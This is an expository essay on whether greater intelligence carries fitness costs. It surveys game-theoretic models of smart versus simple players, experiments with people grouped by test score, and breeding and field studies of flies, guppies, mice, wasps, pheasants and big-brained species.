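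The economist Robin Hanson (2003) suggested a third possibility, that people are truly bad at certain kinds of thinking because those who only pretended to be bad at them often got caught. In his example, people who reason well about economics show that they are willing to cross moral boundaries that others hold sacred, which makes others wary of them. Hanson offered little evidence, only a passing reference to experiments that compared economists with other people. But the idea explains how selection could hold back one ability without affecting the rest.

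The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed a different assumption, that a smart player would defect in unpublished rounds. If normal players can work out how smart players decide, a smart player should choose the decision method that does best when others can predict it. Cooperating in every round gives normal players no reason to shun smart players, and it earns 2 per round. On this view, Dai's smart players lose because they ignore the effect of being predictable.

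Dai replied that such restraint could not have lasted under natural selection. In a population where smart players always cooperate, a mutant that defects only in unpublished rounds averages 2.5 instead of 2. Normal players can't read minds, so they can't tell the mutant from other smart players. If a fraction $h$ of smart players are reliable, cooperating with one is worth $2h - 4(1-h)$ on average, which is positive only when $h$ is above 2/3. The mutants would spread until normal players had good reason to avoid all smart players, even the reliable ones.

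Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not produced this kind of reasoning and had given people a sense of honour instead. He and Dai were partly answering different questions, since Dai wanted to explain the past and Yudkowsky wanted to know how an intelligent agent should choose. Yudkowsky's solution works when others can predict an agent's decisions. If they see only a label such as "smart", an honest agent suffers for what others with the same label do.

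### Newcomb's problem

This disagreement is a version of an older one about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

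If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both.

The obvious question for people who take both boxes is "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but that doesn't make them rational. David Lewis defended a similar answer in 1981. Someone who takes both boxes usually finds the closed one empty, and would have got nothing by taking only that box. Opponents of this answer reply that the predictor rewards a choice, which anyone can make for any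 reason, and that a theory of rational choice ought to recommend the choice that pays.

Both sides of the dispute agree that agents who take one box end up richer, so a process that keeps the richest agents will keep them whichever side is right. It is less clear whether that process favors less intelligent agents. If taking both boxes is rational, selection has removed agents for reasoning correctly, but if taking one is rational, the agents who reasoned correctly are also the ones who succeeded.

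Agents that see the problem coming can also avoid it. Before the predictor acts, even causal decision theory recommends becoming the kind of agent that will take one box, because the change will cause the predictor to put in the million. Dai's smart players could similarly avoid their problem if they could bind themselves to cooperate and let everyone verify the commitment.

### How a limited player can exploit an unlimited one

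An agent that always adapts to others can also invite exploitation. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to insist or yield, with these payoffs to "you":

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 2 | 1 |
| You insist | 3 | −1 |

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies repeated games between an unlimited player and one that can use only connected finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move helps determine its next state. "Connected" means that the machine can get from any state to any other, so it can't get stuck in a state where it punishes the other player forever. The unlimited player can therefore experiment safely until it knows how to play against the machine. Gilboa and Samet proved that this player has a dominant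 strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine.

The limited player can exploit this in the game above by using a machine that always insists. The unlimited player finds that insisting brings −1 and yielding brings 1, so it yields, and the limited player gets 3 every round. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The unlimited player could insist too, but that would be pointless because the machine would never respond.

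In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unlimited player has the advantage instead. Gilboa and Samet proved that even if the limited player may use any finite automaton, the unlimited player can hold it to the payoff it could guarantee itself against any opponent. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The unlimited player can go through a list of all finite automata and predict each move with the first one that fits the play so far. Every wrong prediction rules out at least one automaton, so after a finite number of mistakes the unlimited player wins every round.

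The limited player in the first game benefits from being committed to its move. A clever player could get the same benefit if it could irrevocably hand its moves to a simple machine. The advantage also shrinks as more players have it. Suppose a population contains machines that always insist and adaptive players that yield to them and to each other. When a fraction $u$ of the population is adaptive, the machines average a payoff of $4u-1$ and the adaptive players $1+u$. The machines do better only while $u$ is above 2/3, so selection would settle at one third machines and two thirds adaptive players.

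### "Being right is just as good as being smart"

Players can also differ in how deeply they reason about each other. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) asked whether selection would favour the deepest reasoners. That result would have justified the common assumption in game theory that players are extremely intelligent.

The model starts with "dumb" players, each of whom always uses one strategy. First-level smart players know how common each dumb type is and use only strategies that could be a best reply given that information. Second-level players also predict what first-level players will do, third-level players predict both the first and second levels, and so on. The types' shares of the population then change much as in the replicator equation.

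Some games have only one strategy that a rational player could use when everyone reasons about everyone else's rationality. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, that strategy is to defect. In these games, dumb players with any other strategy die out, but those who happen to have the right one do exactly as well as smart players of every level, so the smart players neither die out nor take over. Stahl writes that "being right is just as good as being smart". The same holds in other games if the population's overall behaviour settles down.

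Even a small penalty for reasoning would break the tie. If working out the answer lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 per round, players who defect out of habit steadily replace those who reason their way to defection. Stahl concluded that if maintaining each further level of reasoning reduces the payoff more, there is a limit to how smart the surviving players can be.

Stahl considered the objection that playing one game forever makes things too easy for dumb players, and proposed giving them a separate fixed response to each game, much as simple animals respond differently to different objects. With ten games and three strategies in each, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible dumb types, one of which has the right response to every game. Stahl's model includes every dumb type from the start, but in a real population that one may never have appeared.

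### When deeper reasoning earns less

Stahl's smart players never do worse than dumb ones in the long run if behaviour settles down. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, Mohlin (2009) used a model that fits experiments on unfamiliar games better than Stahl's, and found that deeper reasoners can earn strictly less. Players in Mohlin's model are ranked by how deeply they reason. Type 0 chooses at random, and type 1 gives the best reply to type 0. Each higher type gives the best reply to the mix of types below it. It knows the relative numbers of those lower types, but mistakenly believes that nobody else reasons as deeply as it does.

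In the game of insisting and yielding, insisting is better than yielding only if more than two thirds of opponents yield. Type 0 insists half the time, so type 1 does best against it by yielding. Suppose type 0 is 10% of the population and types 1 and 2 make up the rest. In both columns below, type 2 believes that about nine in ten opponents will yield, so it insists.

| | 80% type 1, 10% type 2 | 40% type 1, 50% type 2 |
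|---|---|---|
| Opponents who actually yield | 85% | 45% |
| Average payoff to type 1 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Average payoff to type 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Type 2 does very well while it is rare. Once it is common, it often meets others that have drawn the same conclusion, and it earns less than type 1, so neither type can eliminate the other. Mohlin proved that in two-strategy games of this kind, selection always leads to a mixture of types. This may help explain why most people in experiments seem to reason only one or two steps ahead.

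Other games give different results. If players only need to make the same choice, every type above 0 does so and they all earn the same. In what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, the strategies run from naive to cunning, and the highest types take over. In the Traveller's Dilemma, for example, two people each name a sum. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense, so the deeper reasoner undercuts the shallower one. But if deeper reasoners can recognize shallower ones, and players of equal depth know that they are equal, several types may coexist even in these games. Including the effort of thinking, which Mohlin left out, would favour the lower types further.

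### When the games keep changing

However, Robalino and Robson (2014) proved in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* that when players keep meeting new situations, those who learn what others want can replace those who don't.

In the model, players take turns moving in a game whose structure never changes, but its outcomes are drawn at random from a pool that keeps growing. Players know how much they value each outcome but not how much others value it. Naive players learn from experience, but they treat every new combination of outcomes as unfamiliar. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and apply what they learn to new combinations.

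This helps because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes to rank than possible games. With 20 possible outcomes and four places where the game can end, chance can produce $20^4$, or 160,000, different games, but each player has only 190 pairs of outcomes to rank. Adding another outcome creates 34,481 new games but only 20 new pairs, so a sophisticated player can catch up, while a naive one falls too far behind to do so.

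Robalino and Robson proved that if new outcomes arrive neither too quickly nor too slowly, the most sophisticated strategy takes over completely, even if it lowers a player's payoff by a small fixed amount in every game. They contrast this with Stahl's work, in which a lucky dumb player could match a smart one. In Robalino and Robson's model, luck does not help for long, because no habit fits games that did not exist when it formed.

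The proof is limited, however, because it relies on a large population in each role, so no individual's choices noticeably affect what others learn. Robalino and Robson point out that with only one player in each role, someone might act against their own preferences to mislead an observer. Their players also have no individual reputations. The model therefore leaves out the ways that normal players punish smart ones in Dai's game and that a stubborn machine exploits an adaptive opponent.

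### Sharper and noisier learners

Learning from payoffs can itself be a disadvantage if the other player is less responsive. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied pairs of players who differ only in how reliably they switch to a better strategy. From time to time a player compares its current payoff with what the other strategy would have earned against the same opponent, and switches with probability

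$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain from switching and $\beta$ is the player's sensitivity. At $\beta = 0$ the player tosses a coin. As $\beta$ grows, the player almost always picks the better strategy.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, the more sensitive learner wins because it defects more often. If sensitivity can evolve, it keeps rising, even though everyone's payoffs fall as defection spreads.

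In the snowdrift game, however, which resembles the game of insisting and yielding, a noisy learner can earn more than a sharp one. In one example, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. In each of the two stable arrangements, one player cooperates and the other defects, and both players prefer to be the defector. Couto and colleagues paired a noisy learner (sensitivity 2) with a sharp one (sensitivity 16). Their formulas give the noisy learner an average of about 0.74 per round and the sharp one about 0.63.

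This happens because the noisy learner often abandons the outcome that pays it less. When it cooperates while the sharp learner defects, switching to defection would lower its payoff only from 0.1 to 0, and it makes this mistake 45% of the time when it gets the chance to switch. Both players are then defecting, and the sharp learner often responds by cooperating, which raises the noisy learner's payoff to 1.5. The noisy learner gives up this higher payoff less often, about 27% of the time, because it has more to lose.

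When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in this game, it rose to about 5.6 and then stopped. In some stag hunts, where players do best if they all cooperate but each risks being the only one who does, the population split into sharp and noisy learners. These results do not depend on any penalty for thinking. But they concern one narrow skill, and a generally intelligent player might notice what was happening and refuse to give way.

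### Experiments with people grouped by test score

Much of the experimental evidence on how people behave in such games comes from the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, who grouped people by intelligence test score and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In their first experiment, cooperation started at similar levels in both groups. According to *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an early account of the work, it then rose to almost 100% among high scorers and fell among low scorers. High scorers therefore did better, at least when they played each other. The final version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), describes the long-run effect of intelligence on cooperation as large and positive.

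A second experiment tested what happens when people of higher and lower intelligence play together. For *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) recruited 214 people in Heidelberg and gave them 36 pattern puzzles from Raven's test, a common measure of reasoning ability. On a later day, 108 of them played in separate sessions for high and low scorers, with 54 people in each group. The other 106 played in mixed sessions. The researchers didn't tell participants how they had formed the groups, and only one guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

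Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. After each round, the pair had a 0.75 probability of playing again, so a pairing lasted four rounds on average. Players then met a new partner, up to 42 times in all. A player who defected against a cooperative partner gained only 2 units and could lose 23 in every later round if the partner retaliated.

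Over the first 20 pairings, the sessions compared with the mixed ones as follows:

| Sessions | Cooperation | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 10 percentage points higher | 2.5 units higher |
| Low scorers only | 22 percentage points lower | 5.6 units lower |

After that, high-scoring sessions no longer differed significantly from mixed ones, while low-scoring sessions stayed about as far behind as before. Low scorers thus gained from mixing and high scorers lost, but the low scorers gained more than the high scorers lost, so average earnings were higher with mixing. High scorers' success depended on who else was in the session, though this does not mean that they earned less than the low scorers they played with.

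High scorers also became harsher in mixed sessions, where they were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them. Low scorers behaved much the same in either setting. Proto and colleagues attribute this to low scorers' more frequent mistakes in remembering a strategy, keeping track of what has happened and updating the plan. In their model, more frequent mistakes push everyone towards harsher strategies, and their estimates of error rates and strategies fit that prediction.

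None of these players knew their partners' scores, so the second experiment doesn't test Dai's idea that people shun those they know to be clever. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) later came closer in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. But the distrust was the reverse of that in Dai's game, with higher scorers trusting their partners less when those partners had lower scores. Dai's normal players had reason to be suspicious because smart players could tell when they wouldn't be found out, an advantage that high scorers in the 2024 experiment didn't have.

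Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When a player's preferred outcome paid only slightly more than the other, higher scorers tried to force it, and coordination broke down. When it paid much more, higher scorers gave way.

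## What did animals bred for better learning or larger brains lose?

Unlike experiments with people playing games, breeding experiments with animals can show what a population gives up as it becomes cleverer over many generations. The experimenter tests animals on one mental ability, breeds from the best performers and repeats this for several generations. Control animals from the same stock live in the same conditions, but the experimenter picks their parents at random. If the two groups end up differing in something else, such as lifespan or number of eggs, that difference is probably a side effect of selecting for the ability.

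Observations of wild animals can't separate causes this clearly, because good health may make an animal both learn well and live long. Genetic drift can also change a small population, so careful experimenters keep several separate lines of each kind. If all the selected lines lose the same thing, drift is an unlikely explanation.

There is good reason to expect some loss, because energy that goes to the brain is not available for growth, reproduction or fighting disease. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest (Kawecki 2010, *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*).

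### Fruit flies that learned faster

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies to remember which of two fruits had tasted bitter. In each generation, flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then offered fresh dishes of both fruits without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit would not have helped for long.

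At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test, and the control lines never did. Within about 20 generations, all the selected lines had clearly improved. With enough training, the control flies could learn the task about as well as the selected flies, but they took longer and had forgotten most of it an hour later, while the selected flies still remembered after three hours. The genes for better learning must therefore have been present in the original population, which came from the wild. Kawecki suggests that natural selection had not made them more common because their benefits were too small to outweigh their drawbacks.

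The clearest loss was in the larvae's ability to compete for scarce food. Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each line into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half of the larvae could survive. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while flies selected for better learning made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the separate lines ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

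The selected flies also aged faster. Females had lifespans 15% shorter than controls and males 10% shorter, and the females' egg-laying declined faster with age. Kawecki considers the faster aging less important than the weakness of the larvae, because wild flies rarely live long enough to age. Many other traits did not change. In good conditions, the selected flies developed as quickly as the controls, grew as large, survived to adulthood as often and laid as many eggs when young. They were no worse at resisting parasites.

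The trade-off also appeared when researchers bred flies for other traits and then tested their learning. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well than controls when young, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (Kolss and Kawecki, 2008) reports that flies bred to cope with very poor food became worse learners.

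Selection for fast development or disease resistance has also produced weak larvae, according to *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*. The weak larvae of flies bred for learning could therefore be a common side effect of strong selection for almost any trait. But that would not explain the reverse experiments, in which flies bred to live long or to cope with a poor diet learned less well, so at least some genes probably improve learning at the expense of other traits.

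### Costs of having an ability and costs of using it

An ability can harm an animal permanently, even if the animal never uses it, or only when the animal learns or remembers something. The harm to the fly larvae was permanent, since they competed badly without ever having faced the learning task.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for a cost of using the ability to learn in the same flies after 57 generations of selection. They divided each of five selected and five unselected lines into two groups of 50 males and 50 females. For 24 days, one group had to learn which fruit was made bitter with quinine, and the bitter fruit changed daily. The other group never encountered quinine. Food was somewhat scarce for both groups.

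Without the daily lessons, selected flies laid as many eggs as unselected ones. With the lessons, they fell increasingly behind the unselected flies from about the twelfth day. The unselected flies, which learned almost nothing, laid as many eggs with the lessons as without them. The decline was clear in only two of the five selected lines, but by the end egg-laying had fallen most in the lines that still learned best.

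This looks like a trade-off between learning and egg-laying, but Mery and Kawecki could not confirm the mechanism. Forming memories may have used up energy that would otherwise have gone into eggs. Or flies with good memories may have learned to distrust both fruits and so held back their eggs. But in that case, the flies with the most confused memories should have laid fewer eggs and learned less well, and the results showed the opposite pattern.

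*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2005 experiment in which flies that formed long-term memories became less able to survive without food and water. It also cites later evidence that flies stop forming this type of memory when food is short, which would spare them this harm when it is most dangerous.

Suppose better learning permanently reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by $p$. Each time the animal learns something, it gains $b$ offspring but loses $u$ through the effort. If it learns $n$ things in its life, the ability pays off when

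$$n(b-u) > p$$

For example, with $b = 1$, $u = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, the animal must learn more than four things for the ability to be worth having. If it can tell when $u$ is larger than $b$, it can avoid losing $u$ by not learning, but it still loses $p$. Permanent losses therefore undermine the first step of the imitation argument, that a more intelligent agent can do anything a simpler one can. The selected flies could not match the controls by behaving like them, because their larvae were weaker competitors.

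### Worms and guppies with both gains and losses

A loss in one trait does not always mean lower fitness, since another trait may improve. Zwoinska and colleagues (2016), in *Selection on learning performance results in the correlated evolution of sexual dimorphism*, bred the roundworm *Caenorhabditis remanei* for better or worse learning about smells, selecting only on the females' performance but measuring the effects in both sexes. According to a summary of this work in *The quick are the dead*, a study of wild pheasants, males from the lines bred for better learning were less active and survived less well but sired more offspring. These males may therefore have been fitter despite their shorter lives.

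Selection on learning did not affect reproduction in females, and virgin females from the lines bred for poor learning lived shorter lives. A gene that improves learning can therefore be associated with a shorter life in one sex and a longer life in the other.

Guppies also showed both gains and losses. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected them for brain size relative to body size, not for learning. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first. In each of three replicates, they started with 75 pairs and kept offspring from the 15 pairs with the relatively largest brains and the 15 with the smallest. The two groups' brains differed by 9% after two generations and by 13.8% in a sample of third-generation males.

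*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the large-brained females were better at learning whether four symbols or two marked the side of the tank with food. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and about 15% fewer offspring than the small-brained fish. The experiment had no unselected lines for comparison, so part of the difference in offspring could reflect a rise in the small-brained fish's fertility rather than a drop in the large-brained fish's.

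To see whether a larger brain improved survival, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, the estimated survival rates were:

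| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

The difference was statistically significant only for females. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained females were better at avoiding the predator, though they did not systematically observe the hunting. Large-brained males were also more colourful, which may have made them easier to spot and offset any such advantage.

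For females, the gain in survival is about the same size as the loss in offspring. A large-brained female was 1.15 times as likely to survive as a small-brained one but had only 0.85 times as many offspring, and multiplying these gives 0.98. On this rough calculation, small-brained females have a clear advantage without predators, neither type has much advantage in streams like these, and large-brained females would have the advantage in slightly more dangerous streams. However, the two numbers come from different experiments, and the fish had almost unlimited food. In the wild, a large-brained fish could need to spend more time foraging in the open to get enough energy, or its better learning could help it find food faster.

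### Is brain size a fair measure of cognition?

The guppy results are relevant to intelligence only if larger brains made the fish cleverer. In 2007, the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe criticized the use of brain size as a stand-in for cognitive ability, and in 2013 they challenged the guppy learning test itself. They argued that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might also have been hungrier, paid more attention to visual cues or preferred four symbols to two.

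Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food during the experiment and all of them ate every day. In a separate test, small-brained females were just as willing to eat as large-brained ones. Untrained large-brained and small-brained fish from the same lines did not differ significantly in their preference for four symbols. If large-brained fish relied more on vision, the visual part of their brains should have been relatively larger, but it was not.

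This answers the objection about feeding well, but the evidence on preference is weaker. The two brain types differed significantly among trained fish but not among untrained fish, which does not prove that training affected the two types differently. Directly comparing the size of the difference in trained and untrained fish would have been more convincing.

A second learning test offers better support. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, trained 36 males for two weeks to find a female at the end of a maze. Over the last three days, large-brained males took an average of 47 seconds and small-brained males took 86 seconds. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first day, and the researchers found no difference in swimming ability or in how quickly the males set off. In the earlier test with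 food, brain size made no clear difference to males. That may be because food motivates males less than mates do, or because larger brains improved some abilities but not others.

*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) warns that two generations of selection are too few to show how much of the difference in brain size was inherited. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who had helped to propose that large brains evolved through a trade-off with gut size, told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and hoped for similar research in mammals such as mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

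### Mice that learned better without larger brains

In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) later found quite a different result in mice. They studied mice bred for a high or low basal metabolic rate, the rate at which the body uses energy at rest, rather than for learning. The cages recorded every attempt to drink. When the researchers replaced the water in one bottle with sugar water, the high-metabolism mice learned to choose that bottle faster than low-metabolism mice, unselected mice or mice bred for high oxygen use during exercise. When the researchers made the water in another bottle bitter, only the high-metabolism mice cut down their attempts to drink from it.

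In another test, low-metabolism mice lost their fear of a cage faster than the others after the electric shocks there stopped. Goncerzewicz and colleagues counted this as poor performance, but the result is ambiguous because recognizing that a danger has passed is also a kind of learning.

The high-metabolism mice did not have significantly larger brains, but the connections between their nerve cells strengthened more after repeated stimulation, a change that researchers associate with memory. They also had larger guts and put more energy into reproduction. They got the extra energy by eating more rather than by taking it from another organ. Needing more food did them no harm in the laboratory, where food was unlimited, but it could be a serious disadvantage in a famine.

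The experiment had only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so genetic drift could have caused some of the differences between them. Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated that the difference in nerve connections was much larger than drift would normally produce. The result is compatible with the guppy experiments, since larger brains and more adaptable connections could be two ways to learn better. It also supports Healy and Rowe's broader point, because anyone who judged these mice by brain size would have missed the improvement.

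### Wasps that lost little or nothing

Wasps provide the strongest evidence against a general law that animals must lose something to become better learners. Liefting and colleagues bred four lines of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, for fast learning and kept four control lines. The wasps found pupae on either blue or yellow paper, and a day later they had to choose between the two colours. Over ten generations, the selected lines improved from about 62% correct choices to 67%, where 50% would mean no learning.

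Liefting and colleagues then measured lifespan, fat reserves, leg length (a standard measure of body size), eggs, offspring and memory over five days. None of these showed a significant loss, and an earlier study of the same lines had found no difference in brain size. But the improvement in learning was modest, so any loss may have been too small to detect. The estimate for lifespan was especially imprecise, ranging from a 12% lower death rate to a 69% higher one.

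The only sign of a drawback to better learning came after selection stopped. The researchers left some selected lines alone for 22 generations and put others through another round of selection every six or seven generations. Both still learned better than the controls, the lines left alone by 17 points and the others by 25. Liefting and colleagues conclude that the ability slowly declines without selection, which suggests that it has a small permanent drawback. However, scores varied too much between generations to compare each line with its own earlier results. The higher-scoring lines had also gone through three extra rounds of selection, which could explain the gap even if the others had not declined.

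### What one learning task shows about general intelligence

Breeding animals for one task can improve their performance on others. The flies bred to remember bitter fruit were also better at avoiding a smell they had met during violent shaking, and remembered it better a day later. According to Kawecki, this test involves a different sense, a different punishment and arguably a different kind of learning, because the flies did not have to do anything to be shaken. Mery and Kawecki also mention that the selected flies did better when rewarded with sugar.

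That is still far from general intelligence, because all these tasks only required flies to connect a signal with something good or bad, not to plan, solve a new kind of problem or outwit an opponent. Liefting and colleagues note that even different kinds of memory can compete, and describe flies whose performance in one phase of memory got worse under selection for another. To show that selection had raised general intelligence, researchers would have to test the animals on many unrelated tasks and find improvement in most of them.

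The drawbacks may also depend on how the animals lived. Laboratory animals usually have plenty of food and no predators, which can hide both the drawbacks and the benefits of an ability. For instance, the fly larvae proved weaker when food was very scarce, and the guppies' survival advantage appeared only after a predator arrived. A few generations of strong selection may also favour genes with harmful side effects that natural selection would remove or compensate for over a longer period. Cauchoix and Chaine therefore caution that these experiments do not show how much the same traits help or harm animals in nature, which researchers can learn only by following animals in the wild.

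## Do cleverer animals and lineages survive better in nature?

To find out how much an ability helps animals in the wild, researchers usually test the animals first, then track which live longest or leave the most offspring. In a study of pheasants, birds that were better at one kind of learning did worse.

### Pheasants that were slow to relearn

*The quick are the dead* describes how researchers in Devon raised 200 pheasant chicks in 2014 and another 200 in 2015 from the age of one day, so that every bird had the same upbringing. At four or five weeks old, each chick went alone into a test chamber and pecked through tissue paper to find mealworms. The researchers put the worms in the ten wells farthest from the door in 2014, and in wells with a blue border in 2015. After giving the chicks time to learn this, they moved the worms to the ten nearest wells in 2014, and to wells with a green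 border in 2015. Psychologists call this second stage reversal learning and often use it to measure flexibility.

When the birds were ten weeks old, the researchers released them into a large pen with no roof. The fence kept out foxes, but the birds could fly out, and those that went farther were likely to meet more predators and find less food. After 60 days, 76 of the 154 birds with complete records were alive. The survivors had been about 30% slower at reversal learning than the birds that died. In the first stage, fast learners survived more often than slow ones among heavy birds, but less often among light birds.

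The fast reversers were, if anything, slightly better at the first stage too, which counts against the idea that fast reversal comes with a weakness in some other ability. They had also explored more as chicks, but a chick's exploration score did not predict whether it survived, which counts against the idea that fast reversers are bold and wander into danger. The researchers also suggest that sticking to a habit was itself useful. The farm's feeders supplied grain reliably, so a bird that settled on one would have met fewer predators and learned where to hide. The researchers did not test this directly, and flexible birds might do better where food is harder to find.

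The result is also less secure than it looks. When the researchers analysed each year separately, the effect was about the same size in both years but statistically significant only in 2014. They measured speed as the improvement between a chick's first 15 choices and its last 15, so a chick that switched almost at once would have had little room to improve and would have counted as slow. Reversal learning is also only one ability, so a bird that is slow at it need not be less intelligent in general.

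### What 45 studies found

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, collected 45 studies of 26 species. Together, the studies tested 211 links between performance on a mental task and a measure of fitness, such as survival or number of young. The last column below gives roughly the numbers to expect if ability made no difference to fitness and every test used the usual 5% significance threshold.

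| Result | Tests | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performers were fitter | 48 | 23% | 5 |
| Better performers were less fit | 14 | 7% | 5 |
| No significant link | 149 | 71% | 200 |

Positive and negative links are both more common than chance would produce, and the positive ones outnumber the negative ones by more than three to one. But published tests are probably not a fair sample, because journals have been less willing to accept papers that find nothing. Larger studies also reported a link less often than smaller ones, although they should be better at detecting a real effect. Most of the significant links held only for some animals or conditions, such as one sex or one age group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so readers can't tell who predicted such a pattern and who went looking for one afterwards. Nearly three quarters of the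 tests involved birds.

Madden and colleagues conclude that the evidence gives "rather weak support" to the idea that ability and fitness are consistently linked. There is hardly any evidence on general ability, since only 17 of the 211 tests used a score that combined several tasks, and that evidence is mixed. Female Australian magpies with higher overall scores on four tasks had more reproductive success, but male spotted bowerbirds with higher overall scores on six tasks had no more success in mating. Broad abilities such as problem-solving were linked to fitness more often than narrow ones such as learning to tell shapes apart.

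Some negative links between ability and fitness have simple explanations. Male prairie voles with poor spatial memory get lost and wander, so they meet more females. Female great tits that are worse at solving problems lay fewer eggs but are less likely to abandon their nests.

### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Biologists also compare whole species. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal survive new or unusual conditions by changing its behaviour, and this benefit makes up for the energy the brain uses. Researchers cannot give hundreds of species the same test, so they use brain size relative to body size instead. This is an imperfect substitute, because the mice that learned better did not have larger brains.

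Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, carried out the first direct test of whether large brains are associated with lower mortality. Across 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, they found lower adult death rates in species with relatively large brains. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* later found that such species also live longer. The hypothesis that large brains help birds survive also predicts larger brains where conditions change more, and Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found this pattern in over 1,200 species.

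Some evidence from individual birds is also consistent with this. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports on 486 small birds in Finland over two winters. The birds that pygmy owls caught had smaller heads than the others, but only when the risk from owls was high. Large-headed birds may simply have been better fed.

Small-brained animals can also cope with difficult environments. Fristoe and Botero (2019) studied 1,280 non-migratory bird species in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. In the regions with the harshest and least predictable winters, these birds tend to have either very large or very small brains, with few in between. The large-brained birds can survive the winter through flexible behaviour, such as storing food. The small-brained ones, such as grouse, have large bodies and big guts that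 can digest twigs and conifer needles, and they produce many young to replace the birds that die. Both groups have persisted in the same climate, so variable conditions do not always eliminate small-brained species.

Large brains also slow reproduction. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, cite an earlier comparison of primates in which species whose relative brain size was one standard deviation higher started breeding 0.6 standard deviations later and gave birth 0.5 standard deviations less often. Their maximum lifespans were only 0.2 standard deviations longer, which seems too little to make up for the slower reproduction. Song and van Schaik found a further benefit that earlier comparisons had missed: across 18 wild primate species, the young of larger-brained species were more likely to survive to breeding age, probably because their parents protected and fed them better.

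With so few species, it is hard to be sure that the brain is responsible. Mothers that breed slowly and avoid risks will keep more of their young alive whatever their brain size. Large brains also don't benefit adults in every group. Among carnivores whose young get a lot of care from helpers, larger-brained species have shorter adult lives, and in whales and dolphins brain size makes no clear difference to adult survival.

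### Do large brains protect a species from extinction?

A trait that helps individuals can still endanger their species if it comes with fewer births, because the population then recovers slowly from losses. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer et al., 2016) compared 474 living species. Those with larger brains had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which raised their risk of extinction. Brain size had no direct effect on that risk except in primates, where larger brains raised it further.

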